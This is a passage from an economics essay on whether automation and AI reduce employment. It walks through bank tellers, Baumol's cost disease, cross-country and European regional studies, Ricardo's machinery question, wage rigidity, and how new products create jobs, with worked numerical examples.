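Then the number of tellers fell. The main official figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, show 607,960 tellers in 2007 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*), about 560,000 in 2010 and 339,200 in 2025. The Bureau expects 294,500 by 2035. A narrower count of full-time tellers, based on a household survey, rose from 274,000 in 2000 to 332,000 in 2010 and then dropped to 235,000 by 2016 (*Employed full time*, 2026, in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database). The survey is erratic from year to year, so it shows the direction of the change more reliably than its exact timing. The decline had already begun when Bessen's article appeared in 2015. The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, later told an interviewer that the country had more tellers than when the cash machine was invented, and Oks wrote his essay partly to correct him.

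Oks blames the smartphone. Once customers could check balances and deposit cheques on a phone, they had little reason to visit a branch. The number of branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30 percent. The best evidence that banking apps caused some of the closures comes from Koont (2023), who recorded when each US commercial bank released its first app. Banks already planning to close branches might have released apps sooner, so Koont used differences in AT&T coverage to isolate the effect of the apps. AT&T was the only US carrier that sold the iPhone for the first few years, which gave banks in areas with good AT&T coverage more reason to build an app. Koont estimates that adopting an app led a bank to close about 6 percent of its branches in a given county. This is much less than 30 percent, but the method would miss closures that affected banks with and without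 apps alike.

*The Decline of Bank Branching*, which covers openings and closings from 2001 to 2023, offers a related explanation. Financially sophisticated households use digital banking more and move their money when another bank pays better interest, so branches in their neighbourhoods earn less from deposits. The pandemic sped up the closures by making customers rely more on digital services.

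Cash machines made it cheaper to serve customers at a branch, so banks opened more branches, whereas apps gave customers a substitute for visiting one. Bessen's formula takes the demand for a product as given, and he lists new substitutes among the things his model leaves out. No one could therefore have used the elasticity of demand for branches in 1995 to predict how many tellers banks would need in 2025. The Bureau expects video kiosks and more capable cash machines to keep reducing the number of tellers in each branch, and banks are no longer opening new branches to offset this.

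### Services that AI makes cheaper

Among services, economists have discussed this question most for software. TPRI (2026), a Boston University research group that Bessen has directed, argues that better tools have made software cheaper and more useful for years, and that customers bought so much more of it that the number of developers grew. This is the same argument as the one about cotton, from the same school of thought, and it describes the past. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) makes the case for further growth, because cheap development makes it worthwhile to write programs for a single person or a temporary need, but it treats the size of the response as an open empirical question. Estimates are even harder to find for translation, which AI has also made much cheaper.

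Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated one elasticity in an analysis it called preliminary (Anthropic 2025). Among similar tasks that businesses gave to Claude, those that cost 1 percent more were used 0.29 percent less. This figure measures demand for the AI, not for the finished service, so it doesn't belong in the formula, where it would imply heavy job losses. If AI makes up 2 percent of the cost of a legal document, a 10 percent cut in the price of AI makes the document only 0.2 percent cheaper, which would barely affect demand even if clients were very sensitive to legal fees.

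The growth in output per worker is also easy to overstate. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* followed more than 100,000 software developers and found that successive AI tools, up to autonomous agents, raised the number of code changes they made by 180 percent in total. The number of projects rose by 50 percent and the number of releases by only 30 percent, which the study attributes to human bottlenecks later in the process. Customers buy releases, so the 30 percent figure is closer to the growth in output per worker that belongs in the formula. With an elasticity of 0.5 and full pass-through, a 30 percent gain in output per worker would cut employment by about 12 percent, while a 180 percent gain would cut it by 40 percent. With an elasticity of 2, the same gains would raise employment by 30 and 180 percent. Human bottlenecks therefore limit job losses when demand responds weakly to price,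 but also limit job gains when it responds strongly.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) states that cheaper services raise demand for an occupation if customers respond strongly to price and technology is a poor substitute for the people who do the work. In 2019, Bessen expected most automation by AI to remain partial for the next ten or twenty years, but AI systems were much weaker then.

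He also warned that if AI quickly made financial, health or other services cheaper, it could use up the unmet demand that was creating jobs in them. In the cloth example, employment rises and then falls back to its starting level as the price drops by three-quarters. The cotton industry had generations to adjust to falling prices. If AI cut the price of a service by that much within five years, people who trained during the boom could be looking for other jobs soon after they qualified.

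## Higher incomes and jobs in other industries

An industry loses workers if its customers buy only a little more when the price falls, but those customers have money left for other things. In the running example with an elasticity of 0.5, customers used to spend 100,000 a year on the product and now spend about 89,440. If they spend the other 10,560 in industries that also take in 100 per worker, those industries can hire about 106 people, as many as the first industry dismissed.

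The numbers match because all revenue in the example goes to workers who earn 100 a year. Every 100 that customers spend therefore employs one person, whatever they buy. The same arithmetic applies when an industry grows, although it is less welcome there:

| Price elasticity | Spending on the product | Change in the industry's jobs | Change in jobs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89,440 | −106 | +106 |
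| 1 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 125,000 | +250 | −250 |

With an elasticity of 2, customers spend 25,000 more on the cheaper product and have to spend less on other things. As long as total spending and wages stay the same, the elasticity determines which industries people work in, but not how many people work. An industry's growth or decline is therefore not, by itself, evidence for or against compensation. Either way, people get more goods from the same amount of work.

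### Where the saved money can go missing

The exact match depends on several assumptions, including that customers spend all the money they save from the product's lower price. If they put a tenth of the 10,560 in the bank, the rest supports 95 jobs, 11 fewer than the industry lost. The gap closes if the bank lends the money to someone who spends it, but in a recession the bank may struggle to find a borrower.

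Customers may also buy imports. If they spend 30 percent of the money on them, 74 of the new jobs appear at home and 32 abroad. Compensation at home is then incomplete, unless foreigners spend their new income on the country's exports.

Other industries may need less labour for each unit of revenue. If customers spend the money on things like electricity or rent, where revenue might be 200 per worker, their spending supports only 53 jobs at first. The rest goes to landlords, shareholders and suppliers, and creates jobs only when they spend it. But in an industry that pays its workers 80 instead of 100, the same money supports 132 jobs. Employment would then be higher than before the innovation, but total pay would be the same and the typical displaced worker would earn a fifth less.

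Finally, the owners may keep part of the saving. Suppose they pass on only half. The price falls to 0.89, the industry loses 154 jobs, and customers have about 5,430 left over, enough for 54 jobs elsewhere. Whether the other 100 jobs are replaced depends on how the owners use their profit of nearly 10,000. Compensation can still be complete if they live in the same country and spend the money there, but most of the lost jobs are not replaced if they live abroad or leave it unspent.

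### Cheaper inputs and higher real incomes

Many products are sold to other firms, where a lower price can also create jobs. If cloth makes up a quarter of the cost of a shirt, a 20 percent cut in its price makes shirts 5 percent cheaper. Even with a price elasticity of only 0.5, shirt buyers would buy about 2.6 percent more shirts. The clothing firms still sew each shirt in the same way, so they need 2.6 percent more workers. An industry that makes its own labour more productive has to sell a lot more to keep its workforce, but one that gets a cheaper input gains jobs from any increase in sales, unless the input replaces its own workers, as accounting software might.

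Lower prices also raise real incomes, meaning what people can buy with their pay. In the running example this creates no extra jobs, because people buy more goods with the same money and the same number of workers produce them. Economists often argue that higher real incomes create jobs by raising demand everywhere, but total employment can rise above its old level only if total spending grows faster than wages and more people are available and willing to work. That can happen when an economy starts with many unemployed people, or when better pay draws more people into work.

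### Why work moves to slow-growing industries

In 1967 William Baumol described a long-run pattern, which *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* (Autor and Salomons, 2018) summarises as labour moving from technologically advancing industries to lagging ones if their products are not close substitutes. Employers in both kinds of industry compete for the same workers, so pay rises in both. A hospital that needs as many nurses per patient as it did thirty years ago therefore has to raise its prices relative to those of a television factory that needs a fraction of its former staff. Because cheaper televisions cannot replace nursing, people keep buying health care even as its relative price rises, and a growing share of the workforce provides it.

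Rachel Ngai and Christopher Pissarides worked out the condition formally in 2007. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which buyers shift from one product towards another when their relative price changes by 1 percent. The economist Richard Rogerson, commenting on the paper by Autor and Salomons, set out a simple version of Baumol's economy in which

growth of industry A's employment relative to B's = (elasticity of substitution − 1) × (A's productivity growth − B's productivity growth)

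This closely resembles the condition for a single industry to gain jobs from its own productivity. If productivity grows by 3 percent a year in A and 1 percent in B, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, then A's employment shrinks by 1 percent a year relative to B's. If they start with equal workforces, after forty years A would have about 40 percent of their combined workers and B about 60 percent. With an elasticity above 1, workers would move towards A instead. Ngai and Pissarides also showed that workers and owners can keep steady shares of total income while an economy goes through these shifts.

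The formula gives only the relative sizes of the industries. In Rogerson's version, total employment depends on how much people want to work. Higher pay gives them a reason to work more, because each hour earns more, and a reason to work less, because people with higher incomes want more free time. If these effects cancel out, productivity growth leaves total hours unchanged. The model assumes that markets clear, so everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one. Baumol's account therefore explains well where displaced workers find jobs, but it assumes that they find them, which is the point in dispute.

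Across the industries that Autor and Salomons studied, employment grew almost 1 percentage point more slowly where productivity grew 1 point faster. Between 1970 and 2007, hours worked in textiles and clothing in developed countries fell by about 4 percent a year while productivity rose by about 2 percent. In health and social work, hours rose by almost 3 percent a year and measured productivity fell slightly.

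### Nineteen countries from 1970 to 2007

Autor and Salomons estimated how technical progress affects total employment, counting both the jobs lost in the innovating industries and those gained elsewhere. They used data on 28 industries in 19 developed countries, leaving out farming, public administration and private households. They measured technical progress by total factor productivity, which is output relative to all measured inputs combined.

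Statisticians use an industry's employment and pay to calculate its productivity, so comparing productivity with either one could produce a link that exists only in the arithmetic. To avoid this, Autor and Salomons replaced each industry's productivity growth with the average for the same industry in the other countries, so the figure for French chemicals excluded France. This also focused on progress shared by many countries, which is more likely to come from technology than from a French strike or tax change. They allowed five years for the effects to appear and found that the effects levelled off after about three.

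They then estimated each link separately. A typical burst of productivity growth (one standard deviation, or about 2.6 percent) was followed by a fall of about 1 percent in the industry's own employment. A typical burst among an industry's suppliers was followed by a rise of about 1 percent. When output in the rest of a country's economy grew by 1 percent, an industry's employment grew by about 0.6 percent. Finally, they multiplied these estimates by the productivity growth that had actually taken place and weighted the industries by size, which gave the following predictions:

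| Predicted yearly effect of productivity growth, in log points | Jobs | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| In the industry itself | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| In industries that buy from it | +0.35 | +0.40 |
| In industries that supply it | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Through final demand | +0.30 | +0.27 |
| Net | +0.48 | +0.54 |

A log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm of a number. For small changes, it is almost the same as 1 percent, but yearly changes in log points add up exactly. Over 37 years, 0.48 log points a year adds up to about 18 log points, or a rise of just under 20 percent. The loss in the innovating industries alone would have been about 8 percent. "Final demand" here means the extra spending that comes from a larger economy.

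By this estimate, the gains more than offset the losses, in both jobs and hours. Employment in these industries grew by about 1.3 log points a year, so productivity growth would account for roughly a third of the increase. The rest must have other causes, such as population growth, more women in paid work and people leaving farming, which the sample excludes.

Services contributed a good deal to the gains among buyers. Telecommunications, wholesale trade, transport and finance all sell to many other service businesses, which employ a large share of the workforce. When those suppliers became more productive, many employers could benefit.

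### More jobs but a smaller share

The same method gave a very different result for the labour share, the part of the value produced that goes to workers. Productivity growth lowered it by 0.14 log points a year in the innovating industries. The effects through buyers, suppliers and final demand each lowered it slightly too, as did the growth of some industries relative to others. In total, Autor and Salomons predicted a fall of 0.27 log points a year. Over the whole period that is about 10 percent, which would take the labour share from 67 percent to about 61 percent.

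Growth in other industries replaces lost jobs without restoring workers' share of income. If a clothing firm sells 10 percent more shirts and makes them in the same way, it employs 10 percent more people. But its profits also grow by about 10 percent, so its workers' share of the value it adds stays the same. Offsetting a fall in workers' share in one industry would require a rise in another, which extra demand does not generally cause.

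Pay can rise while the labour share falls, and real hourly wages in these industries rose by an average of 1.7 percent a year. In the 1970s there was no clear link between an industry's productivity growth and its labour share. The negative link appeared only in the 1980s. Autor and Salomons could not explain why the labour share fell faster after 2000, when productivity growth was slowing.

### Doubts about the estimate

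The economists who discussed the paper at its presentation were sceptical, and raised some serious objections. Rogerson thought the method produced correlations that could not reliably show technology's effect on employment. His main worry was that other events, such as growing trade, affect productivity and employment at the same time, and affect them differently in each country and industry. He argued that moving from national to industry data does not solve this, because calculating the national total from industry results still requires separating the effects of technology from those of everything else.

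The problem is clearest in the final-demand effect, which Autor and Salomons estimated from the tendency of industries to hire when the rest of the economy is growing. But an export boom or a cut in interest rates would also raise output and hiring together without any new technology. Rogerson pointed out a different weakness in the estimate for buyers. The productivity measure already includes some of the progress made by an industry's suppliers, so it can't separate the industry's own progress from theirs.

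The positive result does not depend on any one of these estimates. The net effect would still be a gain of 0.18 log points a year if the final-demand effect were zero, or 0.13 if the effect on buyers were zero. If both were zero, it would be a loss of 0.17. In the discussion, Valerie Ramey mentioned several earlier studies, including some of her own, in which productivity growth reduced employment and hours.

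John Haltiwanger questioned the productivity figures. In the US data, productivity fell over the whole period in 45 percent of the 28 industries, and it is hard to believe that technology got worse for decades in nearly half of American industries. Mismeasurement, regulation and depleted mines may all have contributed. Robert Gordon gave the example of a university that puts up expensive buildings but teaches the same number of students, so its productivity falls although its technology is no worse. Haltiwanger added that innovation can lower an industry's productivity at first, while new firms experiment and many fail, so five years may be too short to observe the full effect. He also noted that, because the measure uses other countries' figures, it leaves the American surge in computing productivity in the 1990s out of the American measure but counts it in every other country's.

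Even perfect productivity figures would not isolate the effect of automation, because productivity also grows for other reasons. Martin Baily attributed much of the productivity growth of recent decades to scale and organisation, such as large chain stores replacing small family shops, or car companies arranging production better with similar equipment. Autor and Salomons acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this kind of progress from automation, and that the two may have different effects. As a check, they also compared industries by the number of patents each received. Industries with more patents also tended to lose jobs, but the estimates were imprecise and covered only the effect within each industry.

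So the gain of 0.48 log points is an average over many kinds of progress. Machines that take over workers' tasks could have a much less favourable effect, and better organisation or new materials a more favourable one. Rogerson considered this the most important question. For a long time before the 1970s, productivity grew steadily while employment rates and labour shares remained stable. If the effects of productivity growth changed after that, the type of progress had probably changed too, and a measure that combines all types cannot show how.

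### European regions and the owners' profits

Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn (2019), in *Racing With or Against the Machine?*, looked more narrowly at computers and machines that replace routine work, meaning tasks that follow a set procedure. They studied 238 regions in 27 European countries from 1999 to 2010, and counted clerks and machine operators as the routine occupations. They separated industries that sell to other regions, such as manufacturing, finance and transport, from local ones, such as shops, construction, schools and hospitals.

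A simple comparison of regions suggests compensation. In regions where routine jobs made up a larger share of employment in the first year, employment grew more slowly in industries that sell to other regions (by 0.12 to 0.24 percent a year for each extra percentage point of routine jobs) and faster by a similar amount in local industries. Total employment grew at much the same rate as elsewhere. This comparison cannot detect gains or losses that all regions shared, so Gregory and colleagues built a model of how the effects spread.

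In the model, computers get cheaper and firms that sell to other regions use them to replace routine workers. Their costs and prices fall, so they sell more and hire people to meet the extra demand. The additional income then pays for haircuts, meals and other local services. The size of this last effect depends on who receives the income, and in particular on where the firms' owners spend their profits. As there were no adequate data on that, Gregory and colleagues calculated two extreme cases:

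| Predicted change in jobs, 1999–2010 | If owners spend profits in the region | If owners spend profits outside Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replacing routine workers | −6.03 million | −6.03 million |
| Higher sales at lower prices | +9.08 million | +9.08 million |
| Spending on local services | +16.59 million | +9.15 million |
| Net | +19.64 million | +12.20 million |

If profits stay in the region, the model predicts nearly two new jobs in local services for each job that higher sales create in the industries selling elsewhere. If profits leave Europe, it predicts only one. In that case the net effect on employment is still positive but no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, with a plausible range from a loss of 6 million jobs to a gain of 75 million. The range when profits stay is also very wide, from a gain of 4 million to 102 million. The journal version, *Racing With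 or Against the Machine?* (2021), focuses more on trade between regions but also concludes that employment grew on balance and that the distribution of the gains matters.

Part of the increased demand for labour raises wages instead of employment. If wages had stayed fixed, the favourable case would have implied 61 million extra jobs, far more than Europe could have filled. Based on earlier research, Gregory and colleagues assumed that a 1 percent rise in wages increases the labour supply by only 0.5 percent, which lowered the estimate to 19.64 million. Even that seems high, since total employment in these countries grew by about 23 million over the period, and the replacement of routine work would account for most of that growth.

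The net effect on jobs also depends heavily on how strongly customers respond to price. In the model, higher sales create 150 new jobs for every 100 routine jobs that machines replace, because the estimated elasticity is 1.5. Other estimates ranged from about 0.5 to 2.2. Gregory and colleagues report similar results with alternative estimates, which is easy to understand if owners spend their profits locally. The net effect is then positive as long as the elasticity is higher than the share of workers in industries that sell to other regions, which is about 40 percent based on their figures. If the profits leave Europe, the elasticity has to be above roughly 1, so an estimate of 0.5 would mean a net loss of jobs.

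This elasticity also measures how readily customers switch between the products of different regions. A region that cuts its prices may take some of its new sales from other European regions, so adding up the gains of 238 regions could overstate the gain for Europe as a whole.

The model predicted which regions would do better, but not very accurately. Where it predicted that the employment rate would rise by 1 percentage point more than elsewhere, the actual difference was about 0.4 points. Some of the shortfall may be due to owners spending their profits in other places. If shareholders in Munich or New York own a factory in Slovakia, its profits may support waiters and builders in those cities rather than in Slovakia.

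## Lower wages and the return to labour-intensive methods

Workers displaced by machines compete for the remaining jobs by accepting lower pay, which pulls down pay for everyone who does similar work. As labour gets cheaper, some machines are no longer worth buying, and employers hire people instead. In theory, wages keep falling until everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one.

### How far wages have to fall

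Suppose the industry in the running example is the only employer in a remote town and sells its product elsewhere. It has installed its machines and needs only 800 workers at the old wage of 100. The other 200 will find work only if the wage falls, and the size of the fall depends on the elasticity of labour demand, the percentage by which employment rises when the wage falls by 1 percent. If employers can buy machinery at a fixed price, the formula is

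elasticity of labour demand = (1 − labour's share of costs) × elasticity of substitution + labour's share of costs × price elasticity

The elasticity of substitution here is the percentage by which employers raise the ratio of labour to machinery when labour becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to machinery. The price elasticity matters because lower wages also make the product cheaper, so customers buy more. If wages are 60 percent of costs and the price elasticity is 0.5, the results are roughly these:

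| Elasticity of substitution | Elasticity of labour demand | Wage at which all 1,000 have work | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 48 | 47,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 64 | 64,000 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 73 | 72,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 82 | 81,600 |

A wage cut of 18 percent is enough if machines and people can easily replace each other, but the wage has to fall by more than half if they cannot replace each other at all. Before the cut, 800 people earned a total of 80,000. In the first three rows, 1,000 people earn less than that total.

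Some workers may not want to work for so little. Suppose that a 1 percent pay cut reduces the number of people willing to work by 0.5 percent, as Gregory and colleagues assumed for Europe. In the second row, the wage then settles at 80 instead of 64, and only 894 people work. The other 106 have retired or gone back to their families, so there is no unemployment, but employment has not recovered.

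### Ricardo, Wicksell and Samuelson

In Ricardo's example, a machine reduces both output and employment while the wage stays the same. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell objected in 1901 that the wage would fall, which would change the result. He imagined ten equal estates, each with 100 labourers who earn 500 shillings a year each and together produce goods worth 100,000. One landowner switches to a method that needs only 50 labourers. Output falls to 77,500, but the landowner's income rises from 50,000 to 52,500 because the wage bill halves.

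The 50 dismissed labourers look for other work, and the wage drops to 450. At that wage, the nine other estates each hire five more labourers and the first estate takes five back. All 1,000 labourers have jobs again, and together they produce 1,001,500, slightly more than before. At a wage of 450, both methods earn a landowner 55,150, so no other landowner has a reason to switch.

Ricardo, however, thought that wages tend towards a natural level, at which workers can just maintain their numbers. Fiaschi and Signorino (2024), in *The Ricardian System and the Industrial Revolution*, express this as an equation:

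growth rate of the workforce = a × (market wage − natural wage)

Here *a* is a positive number that sets the speed of adjustment. If the natural wage on Wicksell's estates is 500, a wage of 450 shrinks the workforce until labour is scarce enough to bring the wage back to 500. But at 500 the new method is more profitable, so every landowner ends up using it. The last column below applies Ricardo's assumption to Wicksell's numbers.

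| | Before | Workforce stays the same | Wage returns to 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers employed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Wage | 500 | 450 | 500 |
| Total wages | 500,000 | 450,000 | 250,000 |
| Landowners' income | 500,000 | 551,500 | 525,000 |
| Output | 1,000,000 | 1,001,500 | 775,000 |

Landowners gain in both cases, but output falls only in the second. Samuelson (1988), in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*, proved the general result. If the labour supply adjusts to keep wages at subsistence, an invention can raise rent and interest while reducing total wages by more, so that output falls. He defended Ricardo again in 1989, in an article called *Ricardo Was Right!*

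Wicksell and Samuelson reached different conclusions mainly because they assumed different things about labour supply. Wicksell took the number of workers as given. He also assumed that they could move freely between sectors (Acypreste and Mollo, 2021, *A questão da maquinaria em Ricardo, Marx e Wicksell*). He accepted that wages might stay below subsistence, with poor relief making up the difference. In Ricardo's account, by contrast, wages below subsistence decimate the labour force (Humphrey, 2004, *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change*).

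The second outcome could also take a very long time. As the workforce shrinks, one landowner after another adopts the new method, so the demand for labour shrinks too and the wage stays at about 450. The wage starts to rise only when all ten have switched and about 550 workers are left. If a wage 10 percent below subsistence reduces the workforce by 1 percent a year, reaching that point takes about sixty years. According to a 1987 economics dictionary quoted in *What is Technological Unemployment* (Küsters and Schneider, 2025), a satisfactory answer to the machinery question would have to follow an economy from its old equilibrium to its new one, which was still hard to do.

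### Full employment at lower pay

Few economists would now apply Ricardo's theory of population to a rich country, but the last column of the table can also describe a country with a wage floor. If the law sets a minimum wage of 500, landowners still employ 500 people, and the other 500 are unemployed.

Wicksell opposed a minimum wage for this reason and, according to Acypreste and Mollo, preferred to let wages fall and subsidise the workers. In his example, when the wage falls to 450, the workers lose 50,000 in total and the landowners gain 51,500. If the landowners paid 50,000 into a wage subsidy, every worker would again receive 500 and the landowners would still be 1,500 better off than before. A minimum wage of 500 would leave less to share, because output would be 775,000 instead of 1,001,500. The calculation assumes that the subsidy costs nothing to run and doesn't change anyone's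 behaviour.

Without a subsidy, the wage cut makes up for all the lost jobs but leaves every worker 10 percent poorer. The 50 displaced labourers used to earn 25,000 between them, while the wage cut costs the 1,000 workers a total of 50,000.

British workers saw little benefit from machinery for a long time. Fiaschi and Signorino report that real wages did not rise significantly in the first decades of the Industrial Revolution. Robert Allen's figures, which they use, show labour's share of national income roughly steady until 1800 and then falling until 1860. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* adds that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, although cotton textiles had become one of Britain's largest industries. Wicksell himself blamed stagnant wages mostly on rapid population growth, which would have held wages down even if new technology was raising the demand for labour.

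### Lower wages and lower spending

A town that sells everything elsewhere can cut wages without losing customers, but in a whole country many of the customers are workers. If 1,000 people earn 64 each where 800 used to earn 100, together they have 16,000 less to spend, and the firms that sell to them need fewer staff. According to Vivarelli, cheaper labour encourages firms to hire, but weaker demand lowers the sales they expect, which discourages hiring.

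Keynes went further in *The General Theory* (1936), arguing that workers can bargain over their money wages but do not control prices. If all wages fall by 10 percent and competition makes firms also cut prices by 10 percent, labour is no cheaper relative to what it produces, so firms have no new reason to hire. Debts are fixed in money, so they become harder to repay. Employers who expect wages to fall further may also delay expanding.

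The usual reply is that the central bank can keep spending up. Keynes accepted part of this argument. When wages and prices fall, people need less money for daily purchases, which tends to lower interest rates and encourage investment. But he pointed out that the bank could get the same result without wage cuts by increasing the money supply. If the bank sustains total spending, the loss of workers' demand need not prevent compensation, and a fall in wages relative to prices can lead firms to use more labour.

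The central bank cannot cut interest rates far below zero, and firms that expect poor sales may not borrow even when rates are low. A rate cut meant to support employment also gives firms a reason to replace workers with machines, because it makes machinery cheaper to own. A long-lasting machine bought for 1,000 costs 50 a year in interest at a rate of 5 percent, but only 20 at 2 percent.

Some evidence suggests that higher wages and higher employment can go together. In *Classical Political Economy and Secular Stagnation*, Cruz Luzuriaga and Tavani (2021) tested a model on data from only one country, the US, from 1990 to 2019. They found evidence that the share of the population in work is "wage-led", meaning that it rises when labour-market institutions favour higher pay. This is not a direct test of Keynes's argument about spending, because the outcome in their model depends on how technical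 change and wage growth respond to those institutions.

### Why firms seldom go back to old methods

The first table shows how much depends on the elasticity of substitution. Calvino and Virgillito doubt that it is high in practice. They argue that a firm that has mastered a technique is unlikely to give it up because labour has become cheaper. The firm has already paid for its machines, so it will keep using them as long as they cost less to run than the workers who would replace them. Its older methods may also require skills that nobody in the firm still has.

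They also cite studies of capital and labour productivity. If firms could easily replace workers with machines, those with more machinery per worker should produce more per worker but less per unit of capital. The studies found either no relationship between the two measures or a positive one. This counts against the theory but doesn't refute it, because a well-run firm may get more out of both its workers and its machines than a badly run one, which could hide substitution within each firm.

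Lower wages can support employment even if firms keep their existing machines, by delaying the next purchase or helping labour-intensive industries to grow. American farmers, for example, took decades to replace horses with tractors. Economists who modelled the change found that wages mattered a great deal, because horses needed more labour and were worth keeping while labour was cheap. Such delays preserve jobs that a machine would have taken, but they also give up the extra output it would have produced.

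Machines are also getting cheaper, and employers compare the wage with the price of the machine. Ricardo wrote that "machinery and labour are in constant competition" and expected rising wages to drive mechanisation. Fiaschi and Signorino, following John Hicks, agree with him that employers make this comparison, but argue that it shifted because machines became cheaper to build while wages were flat. If the price of a machine falls by 5 percent a year, wages have to fall just as fast to keep labour equally attractive, a cut of 40 percent over ten years.

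A more abstract objection is that lower wages might not favour labour-intensive methods. In 1966 Samuelson gave an example with two ways of making the same product. One takes seven units of labour two years before the sale. The other takes eight, two of them three years before the sale and six one year before. The seven-unit method is cheaper when the interest rate is below 50 percent, the eight-unit method between 50 and 100 percent, and the seven-unit method again above 100 percent. Wages are lower when interest is higher, so falling wages would first lead firms to use more labour and then less. *Technical Change, Effective Demand and Employment* uses this criticism to reject the claim that markets will restore full employment after technical change. The example shows that the wage channel can fail, but interest rates this high are rare, and the example gives no reason to think that such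 reversals are common.

### American wages and European unemployment

In the 1980s real pay fell for less-educated American men, while total employment in the United States grew strongly. In much of continental Europe pay held up, but unemployment was high and many people stayed out of work for years. Paul Krugman argued in 1994 that both outcomes had the same cause, a fall in demand for less-skilled workers that was probably due to new technology. In his account, American wages had fallen in response, while minimum wages, unions and benefits had kept European wages up, which reduced employment. His contrast between flexible and rigid wages corresponds to the last two columns of Wicksell's table.

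David Card, Francis Kramarz and Thomas Lemieux tested Krugman's argument in *Changes in the Relative Structure of Wages and Employment* (1999), which compared workers of different ages and levels of education in the United States, Canada and France during the 1980s. As the argument predicts, the relative pay of less-skilled workers fell most in the United States, somewhat less in Canada and not at all in France. But the paper found little evidence that less-skilled French workers lost more ground in employment than similar Americans, as they should have done because their relative pay had not fallen.

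This is strong evidence against the simple version of the argument, but the test compares groups of workers within each country. If rigid wages had reduced employment in France at every skill level, the test could have missed it. Stephen Nickell and Brian Bell raised a different problem in 1995, showing that unemployment had also risen among better-educated Europeans. A fall in demand for unskilled labour could explain only a minor part of that rise.

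Germany fits Krugman's argument better. Patrick Puhani (2008) compared Germany with the United States over the 1980s and 1990s, separating German workers who had completed an apprenticeship from those who had not, a distinction earlier comparisons had often blurred. He found evidence that lower demand for the least skilled had led to job losses because wages were rigid.

Olivier Blanchard and Justin Wolfers (2000) proposed a broader explanation, in which European countries suffered similar economic shocks but those with more rigid labour-market institutions recovered less well. One of the shocks was a slowdown in productivity growth from the 1970s. If labour-saving technology had been the main cause of European unemployment, productivity growth should have sped up.

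## New products and new industries

New products need workers as soon as production starts, whereas lower prices, reinvested profits and lower wages can restore jobs only after machines have eliminated some. Most economists therefore regard new products as the most favourable channel of compensation, and Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz point out that even Marx accepted that they create jobs.

New products also help when people have all they want of older ones, which is the problem that ended job growth in cotton and steel. People who have enough cloth may still want a radio, and the money they save on cloth can pay the workers who make radios.

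### New demand and displaced demand

A new product adds fewer jobs overall than the number of people employed to make it, because some of its buyers have stopped buying something else. In 1986 the economist Yannis Katsoulacos published a model that separates two effects. The welfare effect is the extra employment that comes with new goods and new industries, and the substitution effect is the employment lost when a new product displaces an older one.

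Suppose a new product brings in 30,000 a year and, as in the running example, every 100 of revenue employs one person. Its makers hire 300 people. Buyers get 12,000 of the 30,000 by spending less on the older product that the new one replaces, 8,000 by spending less on other things, and 10,000 from money they would otherwise have left idle in the bank. The makers of the older product then dismiss 120 people and other industries dismiss 80. Subtracting these 200 losses from the gross gain of 300 jobs leaves a net gain of 100.

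If the buyers had drawn nothing from their savings, the net effect would have been zero, just as it is when prices fall but total spending stays the same. A new product raises total employment if people buy it with money they would not otherwise have spent, if they work more to afford it, or if it takes more labour per unit of revenue than what they would have bought instead. Even if none of these conditions holds, a new product can help offset job losses, because customers who have saved 20,000 on a cheaper product are more likely to spend that money if there is something new to buy.

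Cars had a large welfare effect. They ruined the carriage makers, but many buyers had never owned a carriage, each car took a lot of labour to build, and drivers needed garages, fuel and roads. The smartphone had a much larger substitution effect relative to its size. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz list cameras, music players, fax machines and even computers among the things it replaced. It also created work for app developers and phone networks, and the jobs it created and destroyed would be very hard to count in full. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz judge that cars created far more work than home computers later did, or than AI has so far.

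### The Harrison model

The most widely used method for measuring these effects in firms comes from Harrison, Jaumandreu and colleagues (2014), in *Does innovation stimulate employment?* They used an official survey of about 20,000 manufacturing and service firms in France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, covering 1998 to 2000. The survey asked each firm what share of its sales in 2000 came from products it had introduced since 1998. With that figure, they could estimate separately how many workers a firm needed for its old products and for its new ones:

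l = α₀ + α₁d + g₁ + βg₂ + ε

The terms have these meanings:

- l is the percentage growth in the firm's employment over the period.
- α₀ is the change in employment at a firm that introduces nothing new and whose sales stay the same. It is normally negative, because firms learn to make their existing products with less labour.
- d is 1 if the firm introduced a new process but no new product, and 0 otherwise. α₁ is the further change in employment at such firms.
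- g₁ is the growth in sales of old products, after an adjustment for price changes in the industry. The model assumes that 10 percent more sales need 10 percent more workers.
- g₂ is the sales of new products as a percentage of the firm's sales at the start.
- β is the labour that new products need per unit of sales, relative to old ones. If β is 1, they need the same amount, and if it is below 1, they need less.
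- ε covers everything else that affects the firm's employment.

Take a firm with 100 employees, an α₀ of −6 and a β of 1. Sales of its old products fall by 15 percent, and its new products bring in 35 percent of its former revenue. Employment grows by 35 − 15 − 6 = 14 percent, so the firm ends up with 114 people. If β were 0.8, the new products would need only 28 people instead of 35, and the firm would end up with 107.

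In manufacturing, Harrison and colleagues estimated β, the labour new products need relative to old ones, at 0.98 in France, 1.01 in Germany, 1.02 in Spain and 0.99 in the United Kingdom. In services the estimates ranged from 0.92 to 1.16. In both sectors, new products needed about as much labour as old ones. Process innovation alone reduced employment by about 6 percent at German manufacturers and, less certainly, by 3.5 percent at British ones. It had no clear effect in French or Spanish manufacturing, or in services in any of the four countries.

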